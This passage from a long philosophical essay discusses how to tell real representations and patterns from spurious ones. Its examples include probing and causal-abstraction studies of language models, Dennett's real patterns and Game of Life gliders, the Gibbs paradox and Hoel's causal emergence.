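Ritchie and colleagues still think that predicting behaviour is not enough, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They give more weight to cases where the detailed arrangement of activity patterns fits a psychological model. For example, people categorise an object faster when its pattern lies further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of decision-making predicts. This is better evidence, but their objection seems to apply to it too, because a region whose activity matched that of the region the brain uses closely enough would reproduce those distances.

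### Usable by which decoder?

The signals leaving the eye contain everything a person will learn about an object by sight, including whose face it is. Identifying a face from them takes much more processing, so neuroscientists usually say that the retina does not represent identity "explicitly". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that this depends on the decoder. The person whose retina it is has a sufficiently specialised decoder in their head. One could say the retina represents the face for that person but not for an eavesdropper with a simpler decoder, just as an encrypted file represents its contents only for those who can decrypt it.

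This makes representation depend on a decoding mechanism rather than on an observer. The rest of the visual system can recover the face whatever a neuroscientist thinks. But a system may not use a state that it could use, and Baker and colleagues separate three ideas of representation that researchers often conflate: a state that carries information, a state that some system could use, and a state that the system does use.

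The difference matters for explaining error. People who have just put on prism glasses that swap left and right may reach left for an object on their right. Their visual system carries as much information about the object as before, so the amount of information cannot explain the error. The reach counts as a mistake because their movements still depend on the old relation between the signal and the object's position. Millikan's theory, which starts from the systems that use a sign, would also explain the mistake by how those systems use the signal.

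### Probes and random labels

Researchers who study artificial networks call their decoders *probes*. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from its list, choosing among 45 tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent, and a small neural network with a layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent.

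Hewitt and Liang then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and retrained the probes. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, but the tags followed no pattern, so a probe could only memorise them word by word. The linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on this *control task* and the neural-network probe 92.8 per cent. ELMo can't have represented categories that the researchers had just made up, so it supplied only enough information to tell the words apart. The neural-network probe's high score on real parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech, since the probe did nearly as well with arbitrary categories.

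The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call *selectivity*, is an imperfect correction. Pimentel and others objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control task removes the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe only has to memorise each word's tag. Restricting researchers to linear probes also has a drawback. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form it cannot detect.

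A selective probe can also find information that the network never uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a network's later layers may be unable to use what a probe can decode. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that models can encode properties of language that their training task did not require. It recommends removing or changing the information to see whether later processing changes as expected.

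### Swapping states between sentences

*Causal abstraction* develops this idea into a test of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers match the algorithm's steps to parts of the network's internal state, then check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the corresponding step.

If a sentence introduces Juana and then Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm could find it by noting whether the giver was named first or second and then outputting the other name. To test whether a language model works this way, researchers run it on this sentence and on another in which the giver was named first. They use a reversible mapping to translate both internal states into new coordinates, then copy the coordinates thought to record the giver's position from the second state into the first. They translate the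 result back and let the model finish. If the model uses this algorithm and those coordinates do record the giver's position, it should now answer "Kristi".

The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually train the mapping on many swaps to make the model give those answers, then test it on new ones. Most studies allow only linear mappings, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

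Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any network matches any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as sentences do.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some possible state that would lead to each output.
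- The network has room to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers.

They also trained mappings on the task with the two names, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger models had learned the task. Yet a complex mapping scored 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

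### How close this is to the rock

Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard treat this result as a triviality argument in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The mapping satisfies conditions like Chalmers's because it covers what the network would do after a swap as well as what it does on an ordinary run, and because each step of the algorithm has its own coordinate.

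The proof is more like Chalmers's strip of paper than Putnam's rock. Since no layer loses information about the input, each layer is in effect a complete record of it, and the spare neurons preserve the results of earlier steps. Chalmers's strip soon became too long for anyone to build. The theorem avoids this problem by treating a neuron's activity as a number with unlimited decimal places, which can hold a record of any length.

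Unlike Putnam's theorem, this one does not apply to every ordinary object, because it assumes that the network can already do the task. The random models do not meet that assumption, so the experiments go beyond what the theorem guarantees. The most likely explanation for their perfect scores is that the mapping had learned the task itself and used the model only to produce the names. The mapping would then be like a set of chess labels that someone had assigned to a waterfall by running a chess program.

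A mapping that exists may still be hard to find. In another experiment, small networks had to judge whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were the same in both pairs or different in both. Mappings to one proposed algorithm scored about 50 per cent however complex they were, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that even the most complex mapping was too small.

### Which mappings count

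The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, as Millhouse did for physical computation. In the largest Pythia model, scores with a linear mapping rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while a complex mapping scored nearly 100 per cent throughout. Allowing only linear mappings therefore excludes most of the spurious matches with untrained models, but it can also exclude real structure. In 2024 Csordás and others found that small networks trained to repeat sequences used the direction of a pattern of activity to record a symbol, and the pattern's size to record the symbol's place in the sequence. A linear mapping cannot separate the symbol from its place.

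Allowing only linear mappings doesn't exclude every spurious match either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing else in the model. A linear mapping can include a coordinate halfway between this neuron and the direction of activity that controls the verb. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes the neuron's activity and shifts activity along the verb direction by the same amount. If the shift is large enough, "the man is" becomes "the man are", and the subject's gender seems to control the verb.

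The researchers found real cases of this with linear mappings, in tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. An intervention that changes behaviour shows that the information is not merely decodable, unless the intervention itself connects the information to the behaviour, as the mapping did here. Also requiring that later stages use the signal when the network runs normally would exclude the added neuron, because no later stage uses it. This requirement is harder to check in a real network, and the researchers acknowledge that even defining when two directions operate independently is difficult.

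Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that under an unrestricted definition a network implements all these algorithms, but deny that every such match explains what the network does. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A mapping between an algorithm and a network that fits only the original examples gives no reason to expect success on new ones. Sutter and colleagues found this failure to generalize in their own experiments, where a mapping trained on one set of names scored poorly on sentences with other names.

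This test excludes mappings that have memorised their examples, without assuming that networks store everything linearly. But people choose which new cases matter, and Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that claims about representation depend partly on what researchers want to explain. The observer's role is still smaller than it may seem, because once someone has chosen the new cases, the network's behaviour determines whether the mapping works on them.

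Their account has more trouble with mistakes. Suppose a network follows the comparison algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same. It seems to misrepresent that pair, but a more complicated algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the answer is correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the answer as an error and push the network towards the simpler algorithm. Training can correct a network in this way, but it would be odd if a network could no longer make mistakes once its training stopped.

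## Gliders in the Game of Life

With a brain or a neural network, researchers have to find out what the small parts do before they can argue about larger patterns. In the Game of Life they know everything about the small parts from the start. The mathematician John Conway devised the game, and Martin Gardner introduced it to a wide audience in *Scientific American* in 1970. It has no players. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time advances in steps. A cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and they determine its next state:

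- If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell will be on.
- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- Otherwise, the cell will be off.

No cell ever moves, yet some arrangements seem to travel. The simplest is the *glider*, which has five cells on:

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
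| ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

At the start, the top cell has only one neighbour on, so it goes off. The leftmost cell in the second row has three, so it comes on. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. After eight steps, none of the five original cells is on. Ladyman writes in *Patterns All The Way Up* that gliders "persist only structurally".

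Suppose a glider crosses an otherwise empty grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Recording every cell takes a million bits per step, while recording the glider takes about 24, with 20 for its position, two for its direction and two for which of its four shapes it has reached. Listing the five cells that are on would take only about 100 bits, but the glider description saves much more work in prediction. A program that applies the rule to every cell for 1,000 steps makes a billion updates, whereas someone who thinks in terms of gliders can divide 1,000 by four and move the glider 250 cells down and 250 across.

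This shortcut works until the glider hits something. An arrangement of cells called an eater destroys a glider in four steps and then recovers its shape. Stray cells can also break a glider up. Generalisations about gliders therefore need a qualification such as "if nothing gets in the way", while the rule for cells has no exceptions.

Enthusiasts have built much larger things in Life, including clocks, wires, logic gates and devices that generate the digits of π (Wolfram, *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation*). A universal computer is also possible. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, quotes an estimate that a version able to copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. He imagines such a machine playing chess. An observer who had worked out which streams of gliders stood for which moves could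 predict the next stream by thinking about chess, without calculating the states of trillions of cells. Someone had to work out the chess moves before labelling the waterfall, whereas the Life machine produces the rest of the game once the observer knows how to read the streams.

### What "the glider is real" adds

Dennett asks whether anything in Life really moves or whether the motion is only apparent. Both sides agree about which cells are on at each step. The rule and the starting arrangement determine the state of every cell, so calling the glider real adds only the claim that a much shorter description, in terms of one moving object, also predicts those states. This claim follows from the facts about the cells, but it is not trivial, because most arrangements of five cells do not travel.

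Wallace (2024) applies the idea to physics in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*. He regards light as a pattern travelling through the electromagnetic field, much as a glider is a pattern travelling through the cells. His chapter appears alongside Ladyman's in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (MIT Press, 2026). Dennett planned to reply to each chapter but died before he could, according to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

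In earlier work, Wallace proposed "Dennett's Criterion". Under this criterion, a large-scale object is a pattern, and whether it is real depends on how well theories that include it explain and predict. He now asks what the word "real" adds to "pattern". If we sort patterns into real ones and mere ones, we have already assumed that all of them exist. If "real" means "useful to treat as real", then a scientist who uses a pattern but refuses to call it real does the same thing as other scientists.

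Wallace answers that no further fact is missing. The small-scale theory mathematically contains the large-scale behaviour, regardless of what anyone finds useful. Describing that behaviour in terms of objects is a choice about how to put the mathematics into words, and convenience can reasonably guide that choice. On this view, "the glider moved" is true in Life because it is a good English description of a regularity that the rule produces.

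### Bars and noise

Dennett's test for real patterns uses six frames, each a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of 90. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, and then added random noise in proportions that varied between frames. In one frame the bars are almost perfect. In two, the noise level is 25 per cent. In the last, nobody can see any bars.

A dot-by-dot description of a frame, called a *bit map*, takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions often takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

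If nine dots are the wrong colour, listing them takes about 90 bits, at about ten bits each. If 225 dots are wrong, a list like Dennett's takes more than 2,200 bits, far more than the bit map. A better code numbers every possible set of 225 dots and gives the number of the right set. This takes about 725 bits, so the bars still pass the test. When half the dots are wrong, even this kind of code takes about 900 bits, and describing the dots as bars saves nothing over the bit map.

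Dennett concludes that the last frame has no bars, although the program that produced the other frames also produced this one. For Dretske and Millikan, history determines what a signal means, but a frame does not contain bars just because a bar-printing program produced it. Dennett thinks a pattern no one could ever discern is close to a contradiction, because a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised.

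On this view, a pattern can exist without any actual observer detecting it, as long as a possible observer could. If someone rewrote a frame as a string of symbols, each standing for four dots, people would probably not notice the pattern, but a creature with different senses might see it at once. The data would be equally compressible either way.

The criterion depends on the choice of language because description length does. Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, points out that any finite data, even the noisiest frame, have a one-bit description on a computer built for the purpose. He replies that a small machine with nothing stored in it is a more natural standard. He adds that even if patterns are relative to a machine, they are not relative to anyone's opinion, since people can be wrong about what their own brains could compress.

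### Rival patterns in the same data

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, gives a small example of competing descriptions, using the string 0110111001101110. He adds the length of a repeating unit to the number of digits it gets wrong, and for simplicity ignores the cost of the instruction to repeat. Repeating 01 eight times costs 2 + 10 = 12 bits, and repeating 01101111 twice costs 8 + 2 = 10. Both beat the 16 bits of the string itself. Two other patterns do better still:

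| Pattern | Length of unit | Wrong digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, eight times | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 01101110, twice | 8 | 0 | 8 |

By this count, the simple, rough pattern ties with the longer, exact one, but only because each error adds a single bit. If the description also has to specify which six digits are wrong, the rough pattern needs about 15 bits and the exact one needs clearly fewer.

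Dennett thinks some ties cannot be resolved this way. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown uses a complicated one with an error rate of 5 per cent. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if it were an illusion, and he is getting rich. Which pattern is better depends on how much errors cost and how much effort each bettor can put in. Gładziejewski similarly holds that an observer's aims and limits help decide which good description to use, but not how short or accurate a description is.

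The consequences are more troubling when the data are a person's behaviour. Brown and Jones might both predict most of what a woman called Ella does, but disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can count his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that both interpretations could work equally well over the long run, and that no deeper fact determines which one describes her real beliefs.

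A result in statistics limits this conclusion. According to a note in The Bactra Review, if the aim is to reproduce the statistics of a whole population of signals, some models predict as well as any pattern in the signals can, and Cosma Rohilla Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that the smallest of these is essentially unique. Two imperfect patterns may still be equally good for such a population, but a single best pattern exists whether or not anyone finds it. It is less clear that one person's life provides such a population.

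### Between Fodor and Rorty

Dennett's main interest was in beliefs. People predict one another very successfully by ascribing beliefs and desires, while ignoring nearly everything about neurons. Jerry Fodor held that this works because the brain contains something like written sentences, which form a cleaner pattern behind the noisy one in behaviour. The six frames did have a cleaner pattern behind them, since the program made them by adding noise to perfect bars.

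But Dennett produced another set of frames almost in reverse. He started with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly applied a rule that made three neighbouring dots all take the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no perfect bars had existed at any stage. Beliefs might be like these bars, in which case they would be real even if nobody ever found sentences in the brain.

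At the other extreme, as Dennett reads him, the philosopher Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the mind of the observer. Dennett answers by comparing belief with astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. People have made money by selling those patterns, but never by betting on them.

Dennett calls his position "mild realism". His argument against Rorty is strong if people predict each other as well as he thinks. His argument against Fodor is more modest, because the second set of frames only shows that order in behaviour need not come from a tidier order inside. Dennett accepts that Fodor might be right about the brain.

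### Every pattern or none

If several patterns in the same data can be real, it is natural to ask where the list ends. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that it never does. He treats a pattern as one component of a data set, and noise as whatever is left after subtracting it. One can subtract anything, so a data set splits into pattern and remainder in endlessly many ways. Here are three ways of splitting Gładziejewski's string, with a 1 in the remainder for each digit that the pattern gets wrong:

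| Pattern | Source of the pattern | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1010101010101010 | 10, eight times | 1100010011000100 |
| 0110111001101110 | 01101110, twice | 0000000000000000 |
| 0010010000111111 | π in binary, after the point | 0100101001010001 |

The digits of π produce six errors, the same number as the repeated 10. Any of the 65,536 strings of 16 binary digits could go in the first column, with a suitable remainder beside it.

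Scientists often use several such splits at once. McAllister's example is the height of the sea. The surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, and about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies. It is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, a small-scale difference of the kind that tides, currents and winds produce. Someone studying the first pattern treats the other two as noise.

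McAllister thinks a test for real patterns must not assume which structures the world contains or depend on anyone's interests. He argues that prediction fails as a test. If a pattern fits new data worse than old data, we learn only that it comes with more noise than we thought, and any limit on how much noise is allowed would be arbitrary.

He argues that compression fails too. Suppose a real cause produces the pattern that best compresses an experiment's results. Someone could change the other causes at work so that they swamp this pattern and a bogus one compresses the new results better, even though the original cause is still operating.

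McAllister argues that because the world produces the whole of a data set, something in the world must produce each component of it. For example, astronomers used to disregard the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight, until Elizabeth Griffin used them in 2005 to study how ozone levels had changed. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

The positive argument does not seem to work. We can describe a basket of five apples as holding 100 apples minus 95, but nobody put 100 apples in it. Similarly, when we split the string into the digits of π and a remainder, those digits occur in both parts and cancel out, so nothing in the world has to have produced them. The ozone case is different because the marks matched something scientists could investigate in other ways.

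One limit on noise is also not arbitrary, because a pattern of binary digits that is wrong half the time does not help predict the next digit. If the string continued, the digits of π would probably match only about half of it, and a program to compute them is in any case longer than 16 bits on any ordinary machine.

The objection to compression is better, but Dennett can accept it. McAllister calls a pattern real if a structure in the world caused it, and Dennett calls it real if it is there in the data for someone to exploit. These definitions give different results for the noisiest frame, because a program for printing bars produced it but no bars can be found in it. McAllister is right that being shorter than the bit map does not single out one pattern as the real one, so philosophers who want a short list of what exists need a stricter test.

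### Stricter tests

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a test for real patterns in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). A real pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which someone found it, and no simpler real pattern can support the same predictions. They measure simplicity by *logical depth*, the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from its shortest description. This measure suits Life well because the rule and the starting arrangement already give a short description of everything that follows, even without mentioning gliders. Describing Life in terms of gliders mainly reduces the number of steps needed to work out what happens.

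The test excludes patterns that repeat what a simpler one provides. McAllister objects that the test seems to leave only one real pattern in any data set, but gives no reason to expect only one cause. The test also refers to what a "physically possible device" could compute. He thinks this relies on physics to settle what exists before we have decided which patterns to trust.

Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, show that the test also counts too many patterns as real. They imagine data *D* made of a random 600-megabyte string *A* written twice. Let *A*₁ be the first third of *A*. Given *A*₁, the shortest program that prints *D* shrinks from about 600 megabytes to about 400, so *A*₁ is a useful partial pattern. A geneticist might similarly know about one repeated stretch of DNA but not the others. Now add 200 megabytes of random junk to *A*₁ and call the result *Q*.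 *Q* shortens the program as much as *A*₁ does, because the program can discard the junk. Nothing shorter than 600 megabytes can reproduce all of *D*, so in their reading of the test no simpler pattern makes *Q* redundant, and *Q* counts as real.

Their solution uses *conditional description length*. K(*D* | *P*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *D* when it can use *P* as an input. A pattern *Q* is dispensable if there is another pattern *P* such that

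K(*D* | *P*, *Q*) = K(*D* | *P*) and K(*P*) < K(*Q*).

The first condition means that *Q* adds nothing to what *P* provides, and the second means that *P* is simpler than *Q*. When *P* is *A*₁, both sides of the equation are about 400 megabytes and *A*₁ is half as long as *Q*, so *Q* is ruled out.

The new test still admits some strange patterns. The string made of every second digit of *A* passes, because no shorter string contains the same information. Suñé and Martínez acknowledge that anyone can make a random string count as real by writing it twice and calling the result data. They answer that the data must come from actual research, but don't specify exactly what that requires.

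In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen argues against defining patterns by compression. A fingerprint could be incompressible and still be a pattern that investigators recognise when it recurs. This example is not decisive, because two copies of a fingerprint compress well together even if one alone does not. Andersen instead defines a pattern by the conditions for identifying it and the amount of error allowed. Under that definition, the tip of someone's nose together with a distant mountain counts as a pattern. Andersen replies that a definition should not have to exclude useless patterns, because excluding them is a job for scientific method.

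According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of "Really Real Patterns" (2021), Tyler Millhouse argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be. He also limits the complexity of interpretations in his account of physical computation. His example of a spurious pattern comes from researchers who scanned a dead salmon and found a signal that seemed to track its understanding of social situations. This complexity test counts against chess in a waterfall, where the labels contain the moves, and in favour of chess in Life, where a fairly short rule could connect streams of gliders with moves. But it makes reality a matter of degree, and it cannot distinguish between equally simple interpretations, such as the AND and OR readings of a logic gate.

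Ladyman emphasises a different requirement, that a real object should show up in several independent kinds of data. Many scientists accepted atoms only when very different experiments gave matching values for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. This requirement excludes most patterns read into a single data set, including π in the 16-digit string. Gliders also meet it poorly, because the grid of cells is the only evidence for them. Ladyman therefore argues against modelling the rest of science too closely on Life, since a property such as temperature has effects in many different settings.

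## The entropy of a gas and the choice of scale

Temperature, pressure and volume describe a gas in three numbers, while a complete description would give the position and velocity of perhaps 10²⁴ atoms. Physicists call each possible complete arrangement a *microstate*. The short description treats a vast number of microstates as the same, and grouping detailed states into fewer large-scale ones like this is known as *coarse-graining*. Entropy measures how big the group is. In Boltzmann's formula,

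*S* = *k* ln *W*,

*W* is, roughly, the number of microstates that share the same large-scale values, and *k* is a constant. Engineers use entropy, a standard physical quantity, to calculate how much work an engine can do. But entropy depends on which microstates count as the same, which raises the question of who or what decides that.

### Mixing two gases

Suppose a partition divides a box into equal halves, with one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) on each side at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition. If the gases are different, each spreads into twice its original volume. Every molecule then has twice as much room, so *W* doubles once for each molecule. With *N* molecules in a mole, the entropy rises by

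Δ*S* = *k* ln 2^(2*N*) = 2*R* ln 2 ≈ 11.5 joules per kelvin,

where *R* = *Nk* is the gas constant. If both sides contain the same gas, the molecules mingle just as thoroughly, but the entropy does not rise at all.

In the 1870s the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs pointed out that the figure of 11.5 does not depend on which gases are mixed. The entropy increase stays the same however similar the gases are, but drops to zero if they are identical. This sudden drop is the *Gibbs paradox*.

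The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Gibbs himself had resolved the paradox, although textbooks often credit quantum theory. *The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) reconstructs Gibbs's explanation, in which a change in entropy concerns what it would take to restore the original state, and a thermodynamic state consists only of large-scale quantities. With identical gases, sliding the partition back restores the original state, because each half again contains a mole of the gas at the original temperature and pressure, even though many of the molecules have changed sides. With different gases, someone would have to sort the molecules, which would leave changes elsewhere.

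According to *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality* (Dieks, 2018), most experts no longer find this version of the paradox mysterious. They still debate a second version, in which the standard calculations of statistical physics give an entropy increase even for identical gases.

### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes then imagines that argon is really a mixture of two gases, A1 and A2, which nobody can yet tell apart by experiment. They differ only in that A2 can pass through whifnium, an undiscovered element. Present-day physicists say that mixing two samples of argon never changes the entropy, and all their measurements are consistent with this. They could not tell if one sample happened to be pure A1 and the other pure A2.

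A century later, whifnium is easy to obtain. Physicists put a mole of A1 on one side of a box and a mole of A2 on the other, and replace the partition between them with a whifnium piston. A2 passes through the piston but A1 cannot, so A1 expands and pushes it. If the surroundings supply enough heat to keep the gas at 300 kelvin, the piston does *RT* ln 2, or about 1.7 kilojoules, of work. A second piston, made of an element that lets through only A1, does the same amount of work. Together they do about 3.5 kilojoules, enough to lift a 10-kilogram weight 35 metres. This equals *T*Δ*S* for an entropy increase of 11.5 joules per kelvin.

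The later physicists therefore say that mixing the gases raises the entropy, while the earlier ones would say it does not. Both could be describing the same event, with every atom following the same path. Each group correctly predicts how much work it can get with its own equipment, and for the earlier group that amount is zero.

A physicist who watched the pistons without knowing about whifnium would be surprised to see what looks like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. The argon ends at the same temperature and pressure as it started, yet heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work. Jaynes concludes that the law covers only what people can reliably bring about by controlling the quantities they have chosen to describe the gas. The second group could be fooled in the same way by someone able to separate A2 into two further kinds. Jaynes adds that the discovery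 of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses, came very close to making his story true.

### Relative to a choice of variables

Jaynes calls entropy "anthropomorphic" and says it represents human information. McGlynn (2025) defends this treatment and thinks physicists have largely forgotten it. Some critics find the treatment too subjective. Jaynes replies that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on how much they know about fish.

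The argon example does not seem to depend on what people know, however. Someone who learns that there are two kinds of argon but has no whifnium still gets no work out of them. An automatic engine with both pistons would produce its 3.5 kilojoules even if everyone had forgotten how it worked. The work available depends on which differences between molecules a device can respond to.

Entropy is observer-relative in that it depends on a choice of description, but once that choice is made, the observer cannot choose its value. Speed depends on a frame of reference in the same way. A seated passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Jaynes lets experimenters describe a gas with any variables they like, but only if experiments can reproduce the relationship between them, as they can for pressure, volume and temperature. Putnam's grouping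 of a rock's total states into *a* and *b* would fail this condition, because it was made to fit a single run.

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore distinguish more precisely between what depends on the observer and what depends on the system. The observer supplies a list of what they can measure. The system's dynamics then determine how finely to divide its states, because the division has to be fine enough for the observer to predict what comes next from the current group alone, without earlier history. For example, someone who can see only the position of a pendulum can't tell where it will go next, since it might be swinging either way. They can if they subdivide each position by the direction and speed of the swing. There is a unique best division for a given set of measurements, but two observers with different instruments may get different ones.

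### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued since 2013 that a system can by itself favour one scale over another. Ma and Kanai could use his measure, *effective information*, to choose between groupings of voltages. Hoel (2016) defines it in *When the map is better than the territory* by an imaginary experiment. An experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and sees how much the next state reveals about the starting state. In bits, this is the uncertainty about the next state when nobody knows the starting state, minus the average uncertainty when they do.

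In one of his examples, a system has eight states. The first seven lead at random to one another or to themselves, each with probability 1/7, and the eighth always leads back to itself. If we start the system in all eight equally often, all eight are also equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In seven cases out of eight, knowing the starting state still leaves seven possibilities. The effective information is

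3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 ≈ 0.54 bits.

Now treat the first seven states as one large state. Each of the two remaining states always leads back to itself:

| | Eight states | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next state | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty left once the starting state is known | 2.46 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective information | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |

Hoel calls such an increase *causal emergence* and says that the large-scale description does more causal work. He compares it to sending messages down a noisy line, with the large scale acting as an error-correcting code for causes. If the sender uses all eight states as separate symbols, the receiver confuses seven of them. If the sender uses only two symbols, "one of the first seven" and "the eighth", the sender sends less at a time but the receiver never makes a mistake.

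Noise can also arise without chance, when different states lead to the same next state. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six AND gates in which this often happens. It scores 2.43 bits when described in detail and 3 bits at a larger scale. But if every state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one, the detailed description already has the highest possible score. An isolated system with reversible, deterministic laws would work this way. Hoel leaves open whether physics has this causal structure at the smallest scale, but adds that the measure would still be useful where scientists cannot observe or control that scale.

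### Who chose the experiment?

The two columns of the table describe different experiments. In the first, the system starts in the eighth state one time in eight. In the second, it starts there half the time, because Hoel gives equal weight to the states of whichever description he is using. If we keep the original weights and only group the results, the two-state description also scores 0.54 bits. If we instead start the system in the eighth state half the time, the detailed description scores 1 bit. In this example, the whole gain comes from changing the weights.

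The choice of weights is central to Eberhardt and Lee's criticism in *Causal Emergence* (2022). The paper's abstract calls the uniform distribution "extraneous to the system under investigation". In a published report on the paper, one referee agrees that the choice is arbitrary and traces the point about mismatched experiments partly to Aaronson's *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*.

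Hoel defends his approach by arguing that causal claims are about what would happen under intervention, not how often each state occurs. A randomised trial likewise assigns patients to treatments without regard to what they would have chosen. He also suggests that the weights may sometimes come from nature, when something in a system's surroundings drives it in a regular way. The weights would then be a physical fact, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

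Eberhardt and Lee have two further objections. The first is that a large state may combine causes with different effects. For example, raising someone's "total cholesterol" could mean raising either of two kinds, and the effect on the heart depends on which. Hoel averages over the possibilities with equal weights, but nothing in the system justifies weighting them equally.

The second objection is that the answer can depend on whether a modeller groups the states before or after running the system forward. Suppose that state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 to itself, and that the modeller groups states 1 and 2. On average, half of the starting points in this group are still in it after one step, so the large-scale description predicts that a quarter will remain after two steps. None do, because both states have led to state 3 by then. The eight-state system avoids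 both objections, because its first seven states behave identically.

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, does not object to the weights, but points out that nobody can intervene on a large-scale state without also intervening on the details. The detailed description therefore includes every cause that the large-scale one does, and moving to the larger scale changes only how we describe the system. He accepts that the two-state description explains and predicts better, but not that it has causal powers of its own. He suggests using effective information, as an alternative to compression, to find real patterns in Dennett's sense. This seems a fair reading of the numbers unless causation is just the ability to make a reliable difference, a question Dewhurst leaves open.

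### Hoel's revised theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that the theory should not have depended on equal weights. He now starts from two ideas he finds in most measures of causation. A cause is *sufficient* to the extent that the effect follows when it occurs, and *necessary* to the extent that the effect would not have happened without it. When a thermostat reads 20 °C, the temperature of the room was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of the air molecules was not, because countless other arrangements would have given the same reading.

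One version of the new score divides the information a description carries by the most it could carry with that number of states. For the eight-state system, the detailed description scores 0.54/3, or 0.18, and the two-state description scores 1. If we use the original weights for both, the scores are 0.18 and 0.54, so the larger scale still scores higher. This supports Hoel's claim that causal emergence can be found under the new theory without changing the weights. But with the original weights, both descriptions in this example carry 0.54 bits, and the larger scale scores higher only because its maximum is one bit instead of three. A critic could say that the result still depends on a choice by Hoel, which is now to measure information as a proportion.

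The revised theory also excludes groupings that misdescribe the underlying dynamics, as the grouping of states 1 and 2 did. Hoel now starts with the detailed description, merges states step by step, and records how much each step adds to the score, rather than looking for a single best scale. A computer's circuits, machine code and operating system might each contribute. He calls a system more complex when these contributions are spread more evenly. The result depends on which sequence of mergers he follows, as he acknowledges. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the analysis to the whole hierarchy of scales and shows how to design systems in which a chosen scale contributes most.

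### Scales that predict themselves

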